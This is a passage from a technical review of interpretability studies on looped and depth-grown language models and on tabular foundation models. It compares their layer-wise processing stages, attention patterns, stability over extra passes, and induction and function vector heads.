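The two highest correlations, for Retrofitted Llama and Parcae, call for caution. Retrofitted Llama inherited its weights from the model it is compared with, so its correlation mainly shows that looping can preserve existing stages. The prelude and coda, which run only once, also make up 8 of the 14 layers in each Retrofitted Llama comparison and 12 of 18 in each Parcae comparison. Ouro has neither a prelude nor a coda, so it is a cleaner test of the loop. The paper's main text describes Ouro's match with Llama as close, but the correlation of 0.47 is moderate. On the first pass it is 0.64.

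Parcae's pattern matches that of its one-pass version but differs from those that earlier studies found in older language models. Blayney and colleagues attribute the difference to newer design features that both versions of Parcae share. Looping therefore seems to repeat the stages a design would develop without it, and those stages vary between designs.

Some repetition follows mathematically from reusing the same weights. If X(t) is the input to a layer's attention on pass t and S(X) is the resulting attention pattern, the researchers prove that

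‖S(X(t)) − S(X(t−1))‖ ≤ C × ‖X(t) − X(t−1)‖

where C depends on the head's weights and the maximum size of its input. Once the residual stream stops changing between passes, the attention patterns have to stop changing too. The bound does not explain why the cycle within a pass resembles an ordinary model, or why it appears before the stream has settled.

Averages over heads could also hide changes in individual heads. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) notes that heads in looped vision transformers can take on different roles in different passes. But in the four language models, a layer's attention patterns were most similar to its own patterns in other passes.

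Measures of what the layers compute show a similar cycle. On the ARC-Easy science questions, classifiers trained on the residual stream generally did best near the middle of the block, while the logit lens did best towards the end. Ouro has no coda to turn its features into a prediction, so the loop has to do this itself. In later passes, Ouro's logit lens accuracy first falls, as the early layers convert the prediction back into a form the rest of the loop can use, and then rises again.

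Lad and colleagues defined their late stages using neuron counts that depend only on weights, so the counts cannot change between passes. In Ouro, the prediction and suppression neurons are inside the loop and run four times, starting within the first quarter of the virtual layers. In the other looped models, most of these neurons are in the coda.

Total virtual depth still has some effect. Classifiers trained on Huginn's residual stream improved greatly over about the first ten passes, then levelled off. But the entropy of the logit lens predictions did not fall meaningfully from pass to pass in any of the main models, so extra passes did not simply extend the final sharpening stage.

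### Do the cycles depend on how the model was trained?

Training may encourage each pass to behave like a complete model. Ouro's training scored the predictions after every pass, and Parcae's varied the number of passes, sometimes running only one. To remove this pressure, Blayney and colleagues trained small models with a fixed four passes and scored only the final output. They compared models that looped 4, 8 or 12 layers with an ordinary 12-layer model.

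Repeating cycles still formed in the small models. They resembled the ordinary model most closely when the small models had a prelude and a coda but no input injection. With input injection, the last pass matched better but the earlier passes matched less well. The researchers treat the result with caution because the models were only 512 dimensions wide and trained on 3.7 billion tokens.

Ouro 2.6B is direct evidence that stages don't always stretch as models get deeper. Its developers made its 48-layer loop by duplicating the 24 layers of the 1.4B model partway through training. Each half of the loop separately resembles the whole depth of a Llama model, whereas stretched stages would each take up about twice as many layers as before. A stage that started 20% of the way through the original loop would now start at about 10% and again at 60%. The position of stages can therefore depend on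 how a model got its layers, even after further training.

### Why Huginn has no familiar stages

Blayney and colleagues know of no ordinary model with a pattern like Huginn's. They suggest this is because Huginn normalises the residual stream in every layer, which prevents massive activations from growing.

They tested this explanation in Retrofitted Llama by removing the output of its second-layer MLP, which produces the massive activations. The model's mixing pattern then no longer resembled an ordinary Llama's. This supports their explanation, but the later layers may need the MLP's output for other reasons. The test also removed massive activations from a model that had learned to use them, whereas Huginn never had them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained ordinary models that formed attention sinks without massive activations, so the lack of massive activations may not fully explain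 Huginn's unusual pattern.

Normalisation also affects compression. In Retrofitted Llama and Parcae, the entropy of the residual stream rises and falls much as in their ordinary counterparts. In Ouro, it changes from pass to pass and does not follow Llama's closely, even though the two models' mixing scores are moderately similar. The researchers think that normalising the stream after each pass periodically removes Ouro's massive activations. The three-stage account treats attention and compression as parts of one process, but in Ouro they can follow different patterns.

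### Running more passes than in training

The repeating stages are not always stable. Blayney and colleagues ran the models for 128 passes and measured how far each layer's residual stream was from its value on the last pass. In Huginn, Retrofitted Llama and Parcae, the distance soon became small. Each layer settled on its own fixed vector, so from then on, each pass took the stream through the same sequence of values. Ouro's stream kept drifting, and its stages, which were fairly consistent over the four passes used in training, changed substantially when it ran for longer.

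Input injection helps to explain the difference. For models that do not normalise the stream itself, the update from one pass to the next is

x(t+1) = A × x(t) + B × e + R

where x(t) is the stream after pass t, e is the prelude's output and R contains the nonlinear part of the update. The spectral radius of A, written ρ, describes how repeated multiplication by A makes a vector grow or shrink. When ρ is below 1, the linear part gradually discards the old state while the prelude's output keeps returning. Without input injection, A leaves the old state unchanged, so ρ is 1 and updates can accumulate. In Retrofitted Llama, ρ is 0.48.

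To test the effect of ρ more directly, the researchers trained versions of the 140-million-parameter Parcae model in which A was a single number. Training used an average of 8 passes and never more than 16. At a ρ of 0.25, the mixing pattern and perplexity stayed almost the same when the model ran for up to 128 passes. At a ρ of 1, the residual stream kept growing, the stages drifted, and perplexity rose when the model ran for more passes than in training. The experiment shows that unstable updates can disrupt both the stages and the predictions, but it doesn't show that the change in stages makes the predictions worse.

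Huginn's behavior suggests that extra passes do not need to follow the familiar stages. Its performance stays constant or improves when it runs more passes than it did in training, even though its mixing pattern does not resemble an ordinary model's. For about 0.02% of tokens on GSM8K, the residual stream did not settle to a fixed vector, but even on the question with the largest oscillation, the mixing pattern changed little between passes.

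### Growing a model by copying layers

In a looped model, a layer has to use the same weights on every pass. Depth growth removes this restriction because the copied layers train separately and could develop functions suited to their new positions.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares three models that each run 36 layers in their final form. The first is an ordinary model with about 3 billion parameters. The second is a looped model with ten prelude layers, eight layers that run twice, and ten coda layers. The third grew from four layers to 36 in eight steps. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

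The growth rule, called LIDAS, copies the middle four layers and inserts the copies directly after them. An eight-layer stack becomes

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

where each number gives the layer that supplied the weights. An older rule, MIDAS, divides the stack into fixed blocks of four and copies the middle block. For eight layers it copies the first block, giving 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. Under both rules, the original four layers end up repeating in order through the whole stack. Copies of the original layer 2 therefore sit at layers 2, 6, 10 and so on, up to layer 34 of the final model.

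### Where the copied induction heads end up

The researchers selected the top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score, which is twelve heads per model. In the grown model, these twelve descend from only four heads of the original four-layer model. Seven descend from head 2.9 and three from head 2.10, both of which already had high scores before the first growth step. The other two descend from heads that scored low at first and became induction heads later.

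In the four-layer model, head 2.9 was in the second-to-last layer, at a relative depth of 0.67. This matches where Olsson and colleagues found most induction heads in their five- and six-layer models with MLPs. In the grown model, the original head is still in layer 2 and still among the top twelve, but its relative depth is now 0.06. Its copies can be anywhere from layer 6 (0.17) to layer 34 (0.97). Because growth spread the head's function through the stack, neither a fixed layer number nor a fixed relative depth describes where this head type sits.

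Strong induction heads in the grown model recur at the same head number in layers separated by multiples of four. All three models leave out rotary position embeddings in every fourth layer, but the ordinary model shows no comparable repetition, so this design does not seem to explain the pattern by itself. In the looped model, strong heads in the loop recur eight layers apart, once in virtual layers 10 to 17 and again in 18 to 25.

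Function vector heads follow a similar pattern but develop later in training. The top twelve in the grown model descend from eight original heads, and six of the twelve come from just two of these, 3.13 and 3.15. In each group of four, the copies of 3.13 and 3.15 sit one layer after the copies of 2.9 and 2.10. Yin and Steinhardt found function vector heads in slightly later layers than induction heads in ordinary models. In the grown model, a similar order can repeat many times, so some function vector heads sit many layers before some induction heads.

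### Do the repeated heads matter?

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* also reports mean ablations of 1% to 20% of the heads, which test whether the models rely on them. To separate induction heads from function vector heads, the researchers excluded the top 2% of one type when ablating the other. In the looped model, they treated a head's two runs as separate heads.

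The researchers measured the models' accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each, and how much better they predicted tokens around position 500 of a text than around position 50. Function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for task accuracy in all three models, while induction heads mattered more for the improvement in prediction later in the text. When the researchers ablated larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

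The effect also depended on position in the text. When 9% of heads were ablated, the damage from losing function vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing later in the text. Induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for predicting late tokens in the grown and looped models, but not at any position in the ordinary model.

These results suggest that the repeated induction heads contribute to the predictions. But the grown model's top induction heads have higher scores than the ordinary model's, so ablating the same percentage may remove more induction ability. Each model comes from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the differences.

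### Swapping and skipping blocks

If growth fills the stack with similar groups of layers, a model should still work well after whole groups are swapped. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* on 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters, one ordinary and the others grown four layers at a time. They swapped neighbouring blocks of 1, 2, 4 or 8 layers and measured accuracy on LAMBADA and on a simple reasoning task, in which the model reads a list such as "o=23, k=3, t=13" and has to give the value of one letter.

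| Size of swapped blocks | Ordinary model | Grown models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | Little damage except near the input | Little damage except near the input |
| 2 or 4 layers | Accuracy falls quickly as blocks get larger | Relatively small losses |
| 8 layers, in the middle | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy stays above chance |

Single swaps, which Lad and colleagues used, have nearly the same effect on both models. Larger swaps show that the ordinary model depends more on the broad order of its layers than the grown model does. Swapping layers 8 to 11 with layers 12 to 15 in a grown model puts each layer where a layer with the same ancestor would normally be, whereas an ordinary model has no such repetition.

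The grown models tolerate swapped blocks but still depend on those blocks. Skipping late layers damaged their predictions much more than it damaged the ordinary model's. By contrast, Lad and colleagues found that the middle layers of ordinary models tolerate both swapping and skipping.

The order within each group also matters. Kapl and colleagues found that reversing four consecutive layers reduced accuracy in the grown models much more than swapping pairs of layers did. Accuracy fell most when the reversed layers crossed a boundary between groups, as when the reversal began at layer 6, 10 or 14. The ordinary model tolerated reversals better in its later layers.

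Each position in a group seems to have its own role. The attention sublayer's contribution to the residual stream, relative to the stream's norm, rises from the first layer of a middle group to the last. Skipping the second layer changes the third layer's output most, and the third layer depends directly on almost all earlier layers. This resembles the two steps of an induction circuit. The original induction heads in the 3-billion-parameter model were also in the third layer of four. But the layer-skipping experiment did not trace individual heads, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

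Changing the number of layers added at each step changed the length of the cycle, which is good evidence that growth causes the repetition. In models grown three or eight layers at a time, the attention output aligned most closely with the residual stream at the end of each group. The ordinary and grown 1.7-billion-parameter models had almost the same loss on held-out text (1.96 or 1.97), so models can reach similar performance with quite different arrangements of their layers.

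The grown models also use their late layers more, while many ordinary models have low effective depth. Measured with the tuned lens, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy on the reasoning task by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. The evidence was less consistent in smaller models with 360 million parameters, where one grown model had a lower depth score than the ordinary model on questions that combine several facts.

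Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) found in *From Growing to Looping* that looped models show the same greater reliance on late layers. When they looped the middle blocks of a grown model that had never trained with loops, its accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks up to doubled. Sun and colleagues found no gain from repeating the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, so the benefit of another pass may depend on whether training has already produced repeated blocks.

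### Similar stages in models that read tables

Researchers can use tabular foundation models to test whether the proposed stages depend on language. These transformers read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) examined six of them on 49 binary classification datasets. Each model has 12 or 24 layers in its main transformer.

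In most of these models, skipping the first layer caused severe damage that later layers could not repair. Tables have no split words to join, so lost detokenization cannot explain this damage. TabICL and LimiX-2M, which process the input more thoroughly before it reaches the main stack, depended less on their first layer. Balef and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly convert the encoded input into a form the rest of the stack can use. This fits the suggestion that a language model's first layer completes the embedding.

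The researchers compared the tabular models' behaviour with the four stages of Lad and colleagues.

| Language models | Tabular models | Evidence in tabular models |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Mapping the input | Skipping early layers does the most damage |
| Feature engineering | Building features and labels | Rows with different labels become easier to separate |
| Prediction ensembling | Prediction ensembling | The original decoder catches up with decoders trained for each layer |
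| Residual sharpening | Calibration | Confidence changes after the ranking of answers has settled |

The stages differ in length, and they are clearer in some models than in others. The researchers trained a separate output decoder for each layer, much like a tuned lens, and found that predictions were already good in early layers. Many middle and late layers added little. Prediction ensembling was clear only in two versions of the tabular model TabPFN, where the information was available before the original decoder could read it. The tabular models were also more sensitive to layer swaps than language models.

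The last layer mattered less than it usually does in language models, except when TabPFN predicted numbers instead of choosing between a few labels. To predict a number, the decoder has to distinguish up to 5,000 ranges of values. Balef and colleagues suggest that this makes the final layers more important, as in a language model choosing from a large vocabulary. The importance of the last stage may therefore depend on the kind of output as well as the model's depth.

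A small tabular model that ran one layer six times performed almost as well as a model with six separate layers, using 20% as many parameters. Running the single layer only once did clearly worse. At this scale, the task benefits from repeated processing but does not need six layers with different weights. The looped and six-layer models both performed worse than the largest TabPFN, so the result does not show that one repeated layer could replace the stack of a larger model.
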